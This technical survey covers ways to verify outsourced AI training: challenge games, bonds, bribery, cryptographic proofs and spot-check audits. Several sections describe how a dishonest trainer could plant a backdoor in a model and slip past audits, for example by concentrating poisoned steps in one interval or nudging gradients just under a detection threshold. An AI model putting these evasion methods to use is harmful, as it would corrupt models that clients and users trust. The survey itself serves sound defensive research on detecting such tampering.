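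However, this covers only the cost of making sure that the challenger checks the training. If pG > C, a registered challenger does better by checking than by not checking, but it still loses $10,000 by checking an honest trainer. Nobody would register without being paid at least that much, so the client pays for the training twice, and in practice the attention challenge is a way to prove that a paid auditor did the job.

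### Hidden results and published checkpoints

The attention challenge works only while the result is secret, because anyone who sees the result can compute the required hash. Publishing checkpoints weakens the challenge. If the trainer publishes a checkpoint for each of the first 29 days and hides only the final state, a lazy challenger can download the day-29 checkpoint, re-run day 30 for about $333 and respond correctly without checking the other 29 days.

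The contract can fix this by testing each day separately. The trainer posts a hidden commitment to the day's final state and publishes the checkpoint only after the challengers respond. A challenger has to re-run every day's training to pass every test, and a penalty of just over $333 per test is enough if everyone has to respond. The trainer can keep training in the meantime. This works for challengers who follow the run, but it can't test those who start after the run ends, because the trainer has published every checkpoint by then.

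Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes a way to test rollup validators without hiding the result. The proposer posts its result as the root of a Merkle tree. In a small share of cases, the contract picks a validator at random and asks for the two hashes directly beneath the root, which only a validator that has done the computation would know. Lee finds that penalties under $1,000 and tests in fewer than 1% of cases are enough to keep validators honest. For the $10,000 training run, testing 1% of jobs would require a penalty of over $1 million.

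A trainer could use this test by posting, for each day, the root of a tree over the hashes of all that day's training steps. It could publish the checkpoint immediately, because the checkpoint doesn't reveal the hashes in between. But a lazy challenger could re-run the day only if the contract selects them, unless the deadline for responding is shorter than the re-run, perhaps a few hours. A deadline that short leaves no allowance for censorship, so an attacker who kept an honest challenger's answer out of blocks for a few hours could get the challenger penalised.

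Another weakness of all these tests is that challengers can buy the answers. Anchuri and colleagues compare TRACE and Proof of Diligence, two systems that reward rollup nodes for showing that they executed the transactions. Both rely on the assumption that nodes don't get the execution data from one another. The justification given for TRACE is that sending the data would cost more than the expected reward. This doesn't hold for training, where the hashes of a million steps take up only 32 megabytes and computing them costs $10,000. One challenger could compute the hashes and sell them to all the others.

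### Collusion

A single operator can also register as many challengers. Anchuri and colleagues analyse a reward that the contract splits among all registered identities. If the total reward doesn't shrink as more identities join, it can support at most

1 + 2d / c

independent operators with one identity each, where c is the cost of doing the computation and d is the cost of adding another identity. On Arbitrum One, they calculate a limit of 2 with TRACE's standard settings, and 29 if each proof covers 16 times as much data. For training, c is $10,000 and d might be a few dollars, so the limit is barely above 1. A reward of this kind would pay for one re-run, however many challengers appeared to be taking part.

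A cheating trainer that sees someone has found the fraud can submit a challenge from another account and try to collect the reward from its own deposit. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, therefore suggest that the contract burn part of the deposit. In the example above, the stake is $100,000 and the reward $50,000, so a trainer that wins its own reward still loses $50,000 if the contract burns the rest. But self-challenging halves the trainer's penalty, so the challenger would have to check 43% of the time instead of 25% to keep the trainer indifferent between cheating and training honestly.

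Lee and colleagues also show that rewarding only the first challenger is a bad idea, because challengers would bid for first place in the block and the bidding would use up the reward. An honest challenger could then never recover the cost of finding the fraud. Sharing the reward equally among all valid challengers removes most of the value of being first. If five challengers each spend $10,000 on the re-run and $1,000 on the dispute, the shared reward has to be at least $55,000. That covers their costs only for runs in which the trainer cheated. If one run in ten is fraudulent, the reward has to be about ten times as large to cover the cost of checking the honest runs too.

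Arbitrum is more cautious. It pays only 1% of confiscated bonds to the people who defended the correct claim, refunds their gas, and sends the rest of the bonds to an account that its community controls. An attacker can therefore win back little, and defenders have little reason to race each other, but they also earn little for checking. Arbitrum relies instead on people who have money on the chain and would lose it. In a training job, the main person with money at risk is the client.

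A trainer could also pay challengers to keep quiet. In the example, the trainer gains $20,000 if nobody exposes the cheat and loses $100,000 if someone does, a difference of $120,000. Each challenger would want at least $50,000 to stay silent, because reporting the cheat could earn them the full $50,000 reward. The trainer can therefore afford to bribe two challengers but not three. A named auditor working alone is easy to bribe unless it has a bond or a reputation to lose. When anyone can challenge, the trainer doesn't know whom to pay.

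### Bonds and hardware

Arbitrum bases the size of its bonds on the cost of delay. In late 2024, its main bridge to Ethereum held about $3.4 billion, and at 5% a year, an extra week's wait would have cost the owners about $3.27 million. Anyone who makes a claim must post 3,600 ETH, and challengers need a further 555 ETH and 79 ETH for the finer levels of a dispute. Arbitrum chose these amounts so that an attacker spends about $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. People who can't afford a bond can combine their money in a smart-contract pool without trusting each other.

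A dispute over a training run delays only one job, so a challenger's bond can be much smaller. In the $10,000 example, a false challenge makes the trainer repeat about 1% of the run, which costs $100. It may also hold up the trainer's fee and stake for about a week, which costs roughly another $100, and the trainer has to pay gas. A $1,000 bond would probably cover all this unless the client urgently needs the model.

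The trainer's own stake is a bigger expense. At 4% a year, locking up $100,000 for the 30-day run and a 38-day challenge window costs about $745. With a nine-day window it costs about $427. These amounts are small next to the $10,000 cost of the run, but a trainer running 20 such jobs at once would have to lock up $2 million. This favours large companies, unless small trainers can borrow the money or pool it.

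Hardware is usually a greater obstacle for challengers than bond money. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* aims to let a person with a laptop and a small deposit defeat any number of dishonest validators. This is realistic for a rollup, because an ordinary computer can keep up with the chain, but keeping up with a training run takes a cluster comparable to the one doing the training. At the speeds Gensyn measured, repeating Open-1B's 28-day run would take nearly five months on one of the run's six machines and about three years on a single GPU.

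The length of the challenge period therefore determines who can check a full training run. A challenger with a quarter of the trainer's speed needs 120 days to repeat a 30-day run, and few clients would wait that long. A shorter period limits full checks to people who own or can rent a cluster similar in size to the trainer's. For the largest models, those are mostly cloud companies and rival developers.

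Smaller challengers can divide the work if the trainer publishes enough checkpoints. One step of Open-1B's main training phase would take a single H100 about 15 minutes, so many people could each check a few steps. But someone has to make sure that together they cover the whole run, or they are only doing a spot check.

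## Cryptographic proofs of training

With a validity proof, the contract can accept the weights and pay the trainer as soon as it checks the proof. For the 30-day run in the last section, the contract would need no 38-day challenge period, no reward for challengers and no assumption that any of them is honest.

The proof has to be sound, meaning that a trainer who didn't do the claimed training has only a negligible chance of producing one that passes. On a blockchain it also has to be succinct, meaning that it is small and takes much less time to check than the training took. A proof can also be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. A bank could use such a proof to show how it trained a model without revealing its customers' records. Allen and colleagues note that people in the blockchain world often say "ZK" when they only mean succinct. For a public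 training run on public data, a succinct proof is enough.

The drawback is that nobody re-runs the training as a check, so if the proof system or its code has a flaw, the contract accepts a forged result immediately. The warning about the BN254 curve shows that even a widely used system can have such a flaw. *ZKBoost* reports that earlier proofs of training and inference had gaps that let a provider deviate from the declared computation.

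### Turning a training step into equations

Proof systems work over a finite field, usually the integers modulo a large prime p. Because field arithmetic is exact and floating-point arithmetic is not, nearly all of these systems first convert the model to fixed point.

The earlier two-weight example works as an illustration, with p = 2^61 − 1. In units of 1/16, the weights are 24 and −8, the inputs 32 and 4, and the target 40. The trainer commits to every number in the step and proves that the numbers satisfy these equations:

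- Prediction: 24 × 32 + (−8) × 4 = 736
- Shift by four bits: 736 = 16 × 46 + 0
- Error: 46 − 40 = 6
- Update for w1: 6 × 32 = 64 × 3 + 0, so w1 becomes 24 − 3 = 21
- Update for w2: 6 × 4 = 64 × 0 + 24, so w2 stays at −8

Each rounding appears as a quotient and a remainder, and the equations alone don't determine either one. For w2, the trainer could claim a quotient of −1,000 and a remainder of 64,024. The equation 24 = 64q + r would hold, but w2 would become 992. So the trainer must also prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 63. The proof needs a limit on the quotient too, because 2^61 equals 1 modulo this p, so a quotient of 3 × 2^58 with a remainder of 0 also satisfies the equation. *ZKBoost* describes attacks of this type, in which a trainer deliberately causes overflow, and warns that they apply to machine-learning proofs in general.

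These limits are called range checks. The trainer usually proves them with a lookup, which shows that a hidden number appears in a public table, such as the numbers from 0 to 63. Lookups also handle curved functions like the exponential in softmax.

### Checking a matrix product with sum-check

The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check a long sum while doing very little arithmetic. To check that 24 × 32 + (−8) × 4 = 736, the trainer draws a straight line through each pair of numbers:

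w(t) = 24 − 32t, x(t) = 32 − 28t.

At t = 0 the lines give the first weight and input, and at t = 1 the second. Their product is

g(t) = 768 − 1696t + 896t².

The trainer sends g. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 768 − 32 = 736, then picks a random t, say 5, and computes g(5) = 14,688. It now needs only w(5) = −136 and x(5) = −108 to check that their product is also 14,688.

A trainer who claimed 752 would have to send a different polynomial. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a check at a random t would miss the false claim with probability at most 2/p, about one in 10^18.

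For a sum of 1,024 products, the protocol takes ten rounds, each of which halves the sum. For a matrix product, the verifier first combines the rows and columns at random, much as in Freivalds' test, so that a single sum stands for all the entries. Freivalds' test requires the referee to read all three matrices, but here the verifier needs only one value from each. The trainer supplies these values using a polynomial commitment, which lets the trainer reveal a polynomial's value at one point and prove that the value is right. A contract can't exchange messages with the trainer in every round, so the trainer derives each random t by hashing its own messages so far.

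After multiplying two 1024 by 1024 matrices, which takes about a billion multiply-adds, the trainer needs only a few million more operations for sum-check. Most of the proving work is committing to numbers and range-checking the rounded ones.

The protocol also leaks information about the weights. Anyone who sees g(0) = 768 and knows that the first input was 32 can work out that the first weight is 24. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that sum-check isn't zero-knowledge unless the trainer also hides the polynomials behind commitments.

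### Folding the steps together

Proving every step separately would leave the contract with thousands of proofs to check. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this in their system Kaizen. The proof for step t covers two statements:

1. Step t turned the previous committed weights into the new ones.
2. The trainer holds a valid proof for step t − 1.

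The last proof therefore covers the whole run. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the trainer can prove that it did the check correctly, and much of Kaizen's design aims to reduce the computation this takes. Recursion also prevents the glue-ing attack, because each step has to start from the commitment where the previous one ended.

### Measurements since 2023

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg et al., 2023) starts with logistic regression, a classifier with one weight per input feature, trained on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each (about 4 gigabytes). Preparing the data for the proof took close to an hour, and proving the training took under ten minutes more. The proof was just under 350 megabytes, and posting it would take 14 billion gas.

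Kaizen handled a much larger model, a version of the image classifier VGG-11 with 10 million weights. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that proving each step took 22 minutes with a batch of 16 images, and that the proof was 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to check. The proof size and checking time don't depend on the number of steps. Later papers, including *zkLLMPoT*, give about 15 minutes per step. Arun and colleagues cite 15 minutes for a 125-million-parameter network, which is probably the same result with the network's size overstated.

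If the images were 32 pixels wide, as seems likely from the number of weights, one of these training steps takes about 15 billion operations. A GPU that does ten trillion operations a second would finish the step in 1.5 milliseconds, so proving it took roughly 900,000 times as long as computing it would on that GPU.

*zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per update for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million weights, and a batch of 64. The two times aren't directly comparable, because zkDL's prover runs on GPUs and Kaizen's 22 minutes include folding in the earlier proofs. If the zkDL network uses each weight once per example, its overhead is at most about 2,600 times. The overhead would be lower for a convolutional network, which reuses its weights.

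For language models, the closest result is VeriLoRA, which proves one step of LoRA fine-tuning, including the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a step took about 250 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 for OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model.

### What zkLLMPoT proves

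The October 2026 system zkLLMPoT works at a similar scale, but its "proof of training" covers no training steps. The auditor first fixes an objective, such as the loss on next-token prediction, and a range of acceptable values. The trainer commits to the final weights θ. Only then does the auditor pick the test sequences S, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then proves

v = L(f(θ, S)),

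which says that the committed weights, run forward on S, score v. Like the backward pass, the optimizer update lies outside this statement.

Proving the main transformer operators took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. These benchmarks used an integer copy of the weights and did not include a complete proof for a whole model.

An auditor could use such a proof to find out whether a checkpoint reaches a certain level of ability or scores well on a safety test, but it wouldn't protect a client who pays for a fixed number of training steps.

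### FlashProve and proofs of inference

Proofs of inference have advanced much faster. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* reports that proving VGG16, another image classifier, with plain Groth16 would have taken more than a decade. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which proves that a committed model produced a particular reply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

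The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures for a single NVIDIA H100:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Proving speed | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
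| Time to check it on a CPU | about 17 seconds |
| One-time commitment to the weights | about 39 minutes |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | 72 times on average, 94 at the heaviest load |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At 110 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. For inference, this supersedes the early 2025 estimate by Arun and colleagues that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation.

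FlashProve proves an integer version of the model, while the servers in the comparison ran it in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the two versions diverge on long texts, so an honest provider can't prove the reply it sent. If the provider has to refuse, the refusal leaks a little information about the hidden computation.

Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". The team used the proof assistant Lean to state and prove the protocol's security, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code all match. The proof the protocol produces is too large for a contract, because posting it would take 751 million gas, or more than 12 full blocks. To be used on a blockchain, it would have to be wrapped in a smaller proof such as Groth16.

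### Why training costs more to prove

By the usual rule of thumb, a training step needs three times as much arithmetic per token as a forward pass, but the larger difference is that training changes the weights. FlashProve commits to the weights once, in 39 minutes, and spreads that work over roughly 16 million requests, whereas a trainer has to commit to new weights after every step. On one H100, 10,000 such commitments would take 270 days for Maverick. They would take about 16 days for an 8-billion-weight model with Adam's optimizer state, if the time grows in proportion to the amount of data.

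The optimizer also has to update every weight, rounding several times for each one, and Adam adds a division and a square root. Sum-check makes long matrix products efficient to prove but doesn't help with these small separate calculations, each of which needs its own range checks. LoRA avoids most of this work because it updates only a small set of added weights.

A provider can prove inference on an integer copy of the model because the copy nearly always picks the same tokens. This doesn't work for training, because small differences grow from step to step and an integer re-run would end with different weights. The trainer therefore has to use the proof's arithmetic from the start and accept any resulting loss of accuracy.

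Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the work of proving every training iteration necessarily grows in proportion to the number of iterations. For logistic regression, they instead prove that the final weights lie close to the minimum of the loss. A suitably regularised logistic regression has only one minimum, and the size of the gradient limits how far the final weights can be from it, so one pass over the data is enough. *ZKBoost* uses a related idea for decision trees, checking the finished trees from the leaves upwards, many at a time, instead of growing them again inside the proof. Deep networks have no single minimum to check against, so a proof can't skip the training steps this way.

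### A 10,000-step fine-tune

Suppose a fine-tuning job has 10,000 steps of 3.6 seconds each on eight GPUs, for a total of ten hours, or 80 GPU-hours. FlashProve's overhead of 72 times is the lowest measured for a large model, but it applies to inference, so it is an optimistic lower bound for training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a published estimate of 500,000 times for proving training, close to the figure calculated above for Kaizen.

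| Method | Extra GPU-hours | Time on the same eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| A second party repeats the run | 80 | 10 hours |
| Proof at 72 times | 5,760 | 30 days |
| Proof at 2,600 times | 208,000 | 3 years |
| Proof at 500,000 times | 40 million | 570 years |

The first row leaves out the extra computing time needed to make training reproducible. If reproducibility made training 6.8 times slower, as it did on one machine in the Open-1B tests, the trainer and the second party together would use about 1,000 extra GPU-hours. Even by the most optimistic estimate, a proof would use nearly six times as many.

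VeriLoRA's measured speed leads to a similar conclusion for a real fine-tuning method. At 250 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one A100, not including the time to fold the proofs together.

Waiting time matters less than the table suggests. Every intermediate state is known once training ends, so the trainer can prove many steps in parallel. With 640 GPUs, the 72-times proof would take nine hours, much less than a nine-day challenge period. The client still has to pay for all the computation, and for the same money it could hire dozens of independent parties to repeat the run. Proving a whole fine-tune therefore makes sense mainly when the data must stay secret or the model is as small as a logistic regression.

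### Proofs that tolerate rounding

Converting to fixed point would be unnecessary if a proof could accept ordinary rounding errors. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which both the prover and the verifier round. The verifier always accepts an output within Δ0 of the exact answer, and almost always rejects one more than a larger distance Δ away. It may accept or reject outputs between those two distances.

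Rounding makes sum-check much easier to fool. An error in ordinary numbers can shrink until it looks like rounding, which can't happen over a finite field. Suppose the trainer's total is off by 1. The polynomial it sends must then be off by some e(t) with e(0) + e(1) = 1, and the trainer can choose e(t) = 1 − t. If the verifier picks t between 0 and 1, the error shrinks to 1 − t. After ten rounds, it is typically about 0.00005.

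Bitan and colleagues showed earlier in 2026 how to limit this shrinking within a single sum-check. Das and colleagues extended the method to layered computations, in which each layer's output feeds the next. They choose all the random points from the unit circle in the complex numbers, where they can bound how fast an error shrinks. They set the tolerances backwards from the input layer so that a large error at the output can still be detected at every later check.

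Their results are theoretical, with no running times, and require far more precision than a GPU provides. The number of extra bits their proof needs grows with the depth of the computation times the logarithm of its size. For a depth of 100 and 2^40 operations, that product is 4,000, while FP16 has 11 significant bits. A better analysis may reduce this requirement. In training, an error allowance at every step would also let a dishonest trainer steer the weights over thousands of steps, as with TAO.

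Song's FlashProve-Next keeps the proof in exact field arithmetic but checks the server's native floating-point results against a measured rounding allowance for each operator. Each check starts from the server's own recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one check to the next. In tests on five models, the method rejected no honest result among 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic.

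Song's scheme reduces computation by proving only a random sample of the work. If half of the blocks are bad, k samples miss them all with probability 1/2^k. A provider can secretly try again with new random values, so Song assumes up to 2^64 attempts and asks for about 105 samples in each of three groups, 315 in all. A provider that skips just under half of the computation would still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples. If someone else supplies the randomness after the provider has committed, as a blockchain could, 153 samples give a somewhat weaker guarantee at the one-half limit. Limits of this size would catch a trainer who swaps in a model or format that needs less computation, but not one who alters a few steps to plant a backdoor.

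### Proving only the disputed step

An optimistic scheme can settle a dispute over one operator with a succinct proof, as in the earlier matrix example. If proving takes little enough computation, the trainer can instead prove the whole disputed training step, and the parties only need to search until they find that step. For the 10,000-step job, the search takes two rounds of 100 hashes each. The disputed batch and weights can stay secret.

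How far the parties have to search depends on the proving overhead:

| Overhead | Proving one step on eight GPUs | Proving one operator (1% of a step) |
|---|---|---|
| 72 times | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 2,600 times | 2.6 hours | 1.6 minutes |
| 500,000 times | 21 days | 5 hours |

At the lowest overhead, a false challenge costs the trainer less than 1% of the price of the run, which a modest bond would cover. At the highest overhead, the parties would have to narrow the dispute to one operator first. Either way, someone still has to re-run the training and object in time, so this arrangement makes the referee's job easier but gives no one a new reason to check. The trainer should also build its commitments with a hash function that takes little compute to prove.

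Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a version in which an auditor picks steps to check, so nobody has to repeat the whole run. The trainer commits to the architecture, the dataset and the initial weights before training. At every step it hashes six tensors from each layer and adds the result to a hash chain. After the auditor has signed the end of the chain, a random seed determines which steps to check. The trainer reloads the stored weights, re-runs the chosen step on its own GPUs and passes the results to a zkVM, a virtual machine that proves that a program ran correctly. The zkVM first checks the results against the earlier hashes, then recomputes randomly chosen entries in BF16 or FP32.

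The trainer does the re-running, so its results only need to be reproducible on its own type of hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the trainer's extra cost would be 2 to 10% of the training budget, mostly to make the computation deterministic. Storing 100 steps of weights would take 81 terabytes. Storing the Adam optimizer's state would add at least twice as much, and without it the trainer couldn't prove the weight update.

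These estimates are for a system that hasn't been built yet. The paper estimates that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months, and it lists thirteen open problems. The design has two main weaknesses. First, the virtual machine would have to reproduce the GPU's exact order of additions and its rounding, which NVIDIA doesn't document for its tensor cores. Second, checking a sample of entries is much weaker than sum-check, which catches a single wrong entry. If a trainer altered 1% of the entries in a matrix product, 100 random samples would miss all of them 37% of the time.

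## Trusted trainers with spot checks

Repeating a whole training run takes as much computation as the run itself, and proving it correct takes far more. A client who accepts some risk can pay for much less computation by having one trainer do the run and a checker repeat a random part of it. The trainer needs to have something to lose, so it has to be either a company that the client can identify and sue or a party with a bond in a smart contract. The client then only has to assume that the trainer won't cheat when it can expect to lose more than it gains.

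### The chance of catching a cheat

The trainer divides the run into K intervals and posts a hash of the training state at every boundary. A random number generated after the hashes are posted determines which q intervals are checked. For each one, the checker loads the starting state, re-runs the training and compares the result with the trainer's state at the end of the interval.

Suppose m of the K intervals are false. There are C(K, q) ways to choose q intervals, and C(K − m, q) of them avoid every false one. The check therefore catches the trainer with probability

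P = 1 − C(K − m, q) / C(K, q).

For a single false interval this is just q/K. With 1,000 intervals, of which the checker opens 50, the formula gives:

| False intervals | Chance of catching the trainer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 100 | 99.6% |

If a checker re-runs 50 of 1,000 training intervals chosen at random, it will almost certainly catch a trainer who skips a tenth of the work, but it has only a 5% chance of catching one who poisons a single step. Raising that chance to 90% would require re-running 900 intervals.

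One poisoned step changes every later state, but only the interval that contains it is computed incorrectly. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, point out that the later steps may all be computed correctly from the altered state. A checker who reruns one of them from the trainer's state gets the same result.

Long intervals help a cheating trainer, who can pack more false steps into each one. Suppose a run of a million steps is divided into 1,000 intervals, the checker re-runs 5% of them, and the trainer needs to alter 100 steps. If the altered steps are spread over 100 intervals, the chance of catching the trainer is 99.6%, as in the table, but it falls to 5% if they are all in one interval. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a cheat's best strategy against random checks is to use as few blocks as possible. Re-running 5% of individual steps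 instead would catch at least one of the 100 false steps more than 99% of the time, wherever they were. But the checker would need a saved state before every step, or would have to repeat the training from the nearest earlier one.

Before it commits, the trainer also must not learn anything about which parts will be checked. Jin and colleagues therefore prefer to check after the run has ended. Checks during the run reveal how often the client checks and what it looks at, and the trainer can adjust its cheating to the pattern.

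### Choosing where to look

A checker might do better than random sampling by first checking the steps that look unusual. Xia and colleagues tested this on fine-tuning runs. The trainer reports the loss and the size of the weight update at every step and commits to these values. The checker ranks the steps by how unusual the values are, uses about 80% of its checks on the top 15%, and chooses the remaining checks at random.

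Xia and colleagues altered five steps in 200-step training runs of a model with 7 billion parameters. When they multiplied the learning rate by four, three of the five steps ranked in the top 15% every time, and the checker needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of catching at least one, compared with 74 under uniform sampling. When they skipped updates instead, none of the five ranked in the top 15% in two of three runs, and the checker needed 92 checks, more than with uniform sampling, which ignores the reports.

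They then timed complete audits on a smaller model. Ranking the steps shortened the audit by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but lengthened it by 38% in a test with skipped updates. They set the number of checks knowing which steps were false, which a real client wouldn't know. A trainer who knows the ranking rule can also smooth its reports. Uniform sampling is the safer default, with a few extra checks on odd-looking steps if those checks take little compute.

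Statistical checks can't fully replace re-runs. In the SciCheck system, Nguyen and colleagues compare the gradient statistics of a submitted run with those of a reference run. This caught trainers who reversed the sign of many gradients. Only re-running segments caught fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics, because none of the detectors the team tried rated those runs as more suspicious than honest ones.

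Checking the point where the data enter the model is more promising. Jin and colleagues split the model into blocks of layers and have the trainer commit to the numbers that pass between them. If the trainer swaps in undeclared text at some step, the later blocks can still process it correctly, so the swap shows up in the first block. Checking that block at every step would therefore catch every swap of this kind. In a model with ten blocks of similar size, that is a tenth of the computation. This check doesn't help against a trainer who alters the gradients in later blocks or the labels at the output end.

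### How large the deposit has to be

When detection is uncertain, the penalty has to make up for it. Su and colleagues derive the deposit for their OVIG system by comparing what a trainer earns from honest work and from cheating. The quantities are:

- F, the fee, and D, the deposit that the trainer loses if the audit fails
- c, the cost of honest training, and c′, the cost of the cheating run
- V, what the cheat is worth to the trainer beyond the fee
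- p, the chance that the audit catches the cheat
- r, the chance that the audit wrongly rejects honest work

An honest trainer expects (1 − r)F − c − rD. A cheating trainer expects (1 − p)(F + V) − c′ − pD. Honest work pays better when

(p − r)(F + D) > (c − c′) + (1 − p)V,

so the deposit has to exceed

D > [(c − c′) + (1 − p)V] / (p − r) − F.

The first case is a trainer who only wants to save money, so V is zero. Suppose the $10,000 run from the discussion of challenge periods has a fee of $12,000, and the checker opens 50 of 1,000 intervals with r at 0.5%. Skipping one interval saves $10, so to deter this the fee and deposit together must exceed $10 / 0.045, or about $222. Skipping every interval saves $10,000, but the checker is then certain to catch it, so about $10,050 is enough. The fee alone covers both amounts, so a lazy trainer needs hardly any deposit as long as the contract holds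 the fee until the audit is over.

A backdoor changes the result completely. Suppose it is worth $1 million to the trainer and fits in one interval. Then p is 5%, and the deposit has to exceed

0.95 × $1,000,000 / 0.045 ≈ $21.1 million,

less the fee. This deposit is more than two thousand times the price of the run, and it is also dangerous for an honest trainer, who would lose it by mistake in one job out of 200. That is an expected loss of about $105,000 per job.

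The client can lower the deposit by checking more of the run. The table keeps r at 0.5%, omits the small effect of the fee, and uses a 4% annual rate for the cost of locking up the deposit for 30 days.

| Share re-run | Cost of the re-run | Deposit | Expected loss from false rejection | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 | $21.1 million | $105,600 | $69,400 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $1.01 million | $5,050 | $3,300 |
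| 90% | $9,000 | $112,000 | $560 | $370 |
| 100% | $10,000 | none | none | none |

Sampling saves almost nothing in this example, because re-running 90% of the training costs about $9,900 in total, compared with $10,000 for all of it. If someone could gain a hundred times the price of the run by planting a backdoor, the client should pay for a full re-run.

### Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data

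Jia and colleagues proposed the best-known early form of spot check for training in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer keeps a log of intermediate weights and of the data used between them. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid log: for every entry i,

d(θ(i+1), g(θ(i), x(i))) ≤ ε,

where θ(i) are the weights, x(i) is the data, g is the training update, d is a distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the tolerance for rounding. The verifier doesn't test every entry. For each epoch, it measures how far the weights moved between logged checkpoints, sorts the moves by size, and re-runs the largest ones.

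The scheme was attractive because it needs no special software and runs on any GPU. But later work showed that a trainer can produce a log that passes without training honestly, using fewer resources than honest training takes.

Proof-of-Training-Data came two years later, in the 2023 paper that described the glue-ing attack. It relies on memorisation, because a model does slightly better than expected on examples it has just seen, and the effect fades as training goes on. The verifier checks that each successive checkpoint shows this effect on the data the trainer claims to have used just before it. Passing this check is good evidence that the declared data was used in training, and the method resists several attacks on Proof-of-Learning. Srivastava and colleagues object that it covers only supervised learning and assumes a temporary overfitting that may not always occur.

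Its main weakness is that it can miss undeclared data. Liu and Sharma point out that a convincing trace of the declared examples doesn't rule out a few extra ones mixed in. Gensyn likewise says both methods fail to detect small changes to the data, such as a handful of examples that plant a backdoor.

### OVIG's gradient test

OVIG is the most thoroughly tested scheme of this kind that works on ordinary GPUs. The trainer commits to its state every s steps, and a committee re-runs randomly chosen intervals between these states and votes on each. Since the committee's GPUs round differently from the trainer's, it needs a rule for how much difference to accept.

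Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights. For each interval, a committee member:

1. Loads the committed starting state and re-runs the s steps on its own GPU.
2. Picks one fixed batch and computes the gradient on it twice, at its own final weights and at the trainer's.
3. Subtracts one gradient from the other, number by number, and sorts the differences by size.
4. Checks the sorted differences at 23 percentile levels, from the 1st to the 100th, against a published limit for each level. It does this for the absolute differences and for the differences relative to the size of the gradient.

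The interval passes only if every level is within its limits.

Comparing gradients is better than comparing weights because two weight changes of the same size can affect the model very differently. If the loss near the final weights is ½(100a² + b²), moving a by 0.01 changes the gradient by 1, while moving b by 0.01 changes it by only 0.01. The plain distance between weights is the same for both moves.

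The percentiles address a similar weakness in any single measure of distance. If a million gradient entries each differ by 0.001, as harmless rounding might cause, the usual distance (the square root of the summed squares) is 1. It is also 1 if a single entry differs by 1 and the rest agree. The percentiles distinguish the two cases because they show how the differences are spread across the entries.

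To set the limits, the client or someone it appoints runs a short stretch of honest training before the job and repeats it on many types of GPU. Su and colleagues used ten, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. For every gradient entry, they recorded the largest difference between honest machines, turned these differences into percentile limits, and tripled the limits for use.

They calibrated the limits on 100 steps for a 4-billion-parameter language model (Qwen3-4B), a smaller one (BERT-large), an image classifier and an image generator, and tested them on 3,000 further honest steps. Even without the factor of three, no configuration had more than 0.43% of honest steps rejected. With the factor, they also tested limits calibrated on one dataset, input length, set of trained layers or GPU on another. False rejections averaged 0.055%, and the worst rate was 1.1%, when limits calibrated on mathematical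 text were applied to general instructions.

These rates are for one interval, and an audit checks many. At 0.055% per interval, an audit of 25 intervals would reject honest work about 1.4% of the time, nearly three times the 0.5% that Su and colleagues assume in calculating deposits. Limits calibrated for the exact job should reject honest work less often than the average of these transfers, but a trainer with a large deposit would want that measured.

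Su and colleagues tested four common shortcuts and errors, in which the provider dropped one of ten microbatches, reused an old gradient, computed in FP16 while claiming FP32, or altered the inputs, for example by changing one token or a tenth of an image's pixels. With interval lengths from 1 to 4,000 steps, they attacked 200 of 1,000 intervals. The test rejected every attacked interval, and the differences were usually thousands of times larger than the limits.

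In the fifth deviation, which was harder to catch, the provider knew the limits and added a small push towards a chosen wrong answer at each step, the largest that would still pass the test. With no test, the push changed 86% of the chosen answers on Qwen3-4B and 100% on BERT-large and the image classifier. Under OVIG's limits, it changed none of them and moved the model's scores by only a few millionths.

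They also ran this attack for 100 of 10,000 steps without a test, which was enough to change all ten chosen answers. The image classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.14% to 93.06%, and the language model's barely changed, so a client who only benchmarked the models would have accepted both.

The comparison with a plain distance between weights, in the style of Proof-of-Learning, shows why long intervals are difficult. The table gives the share of chosen answers the attacker could change while staying within each method's limits.

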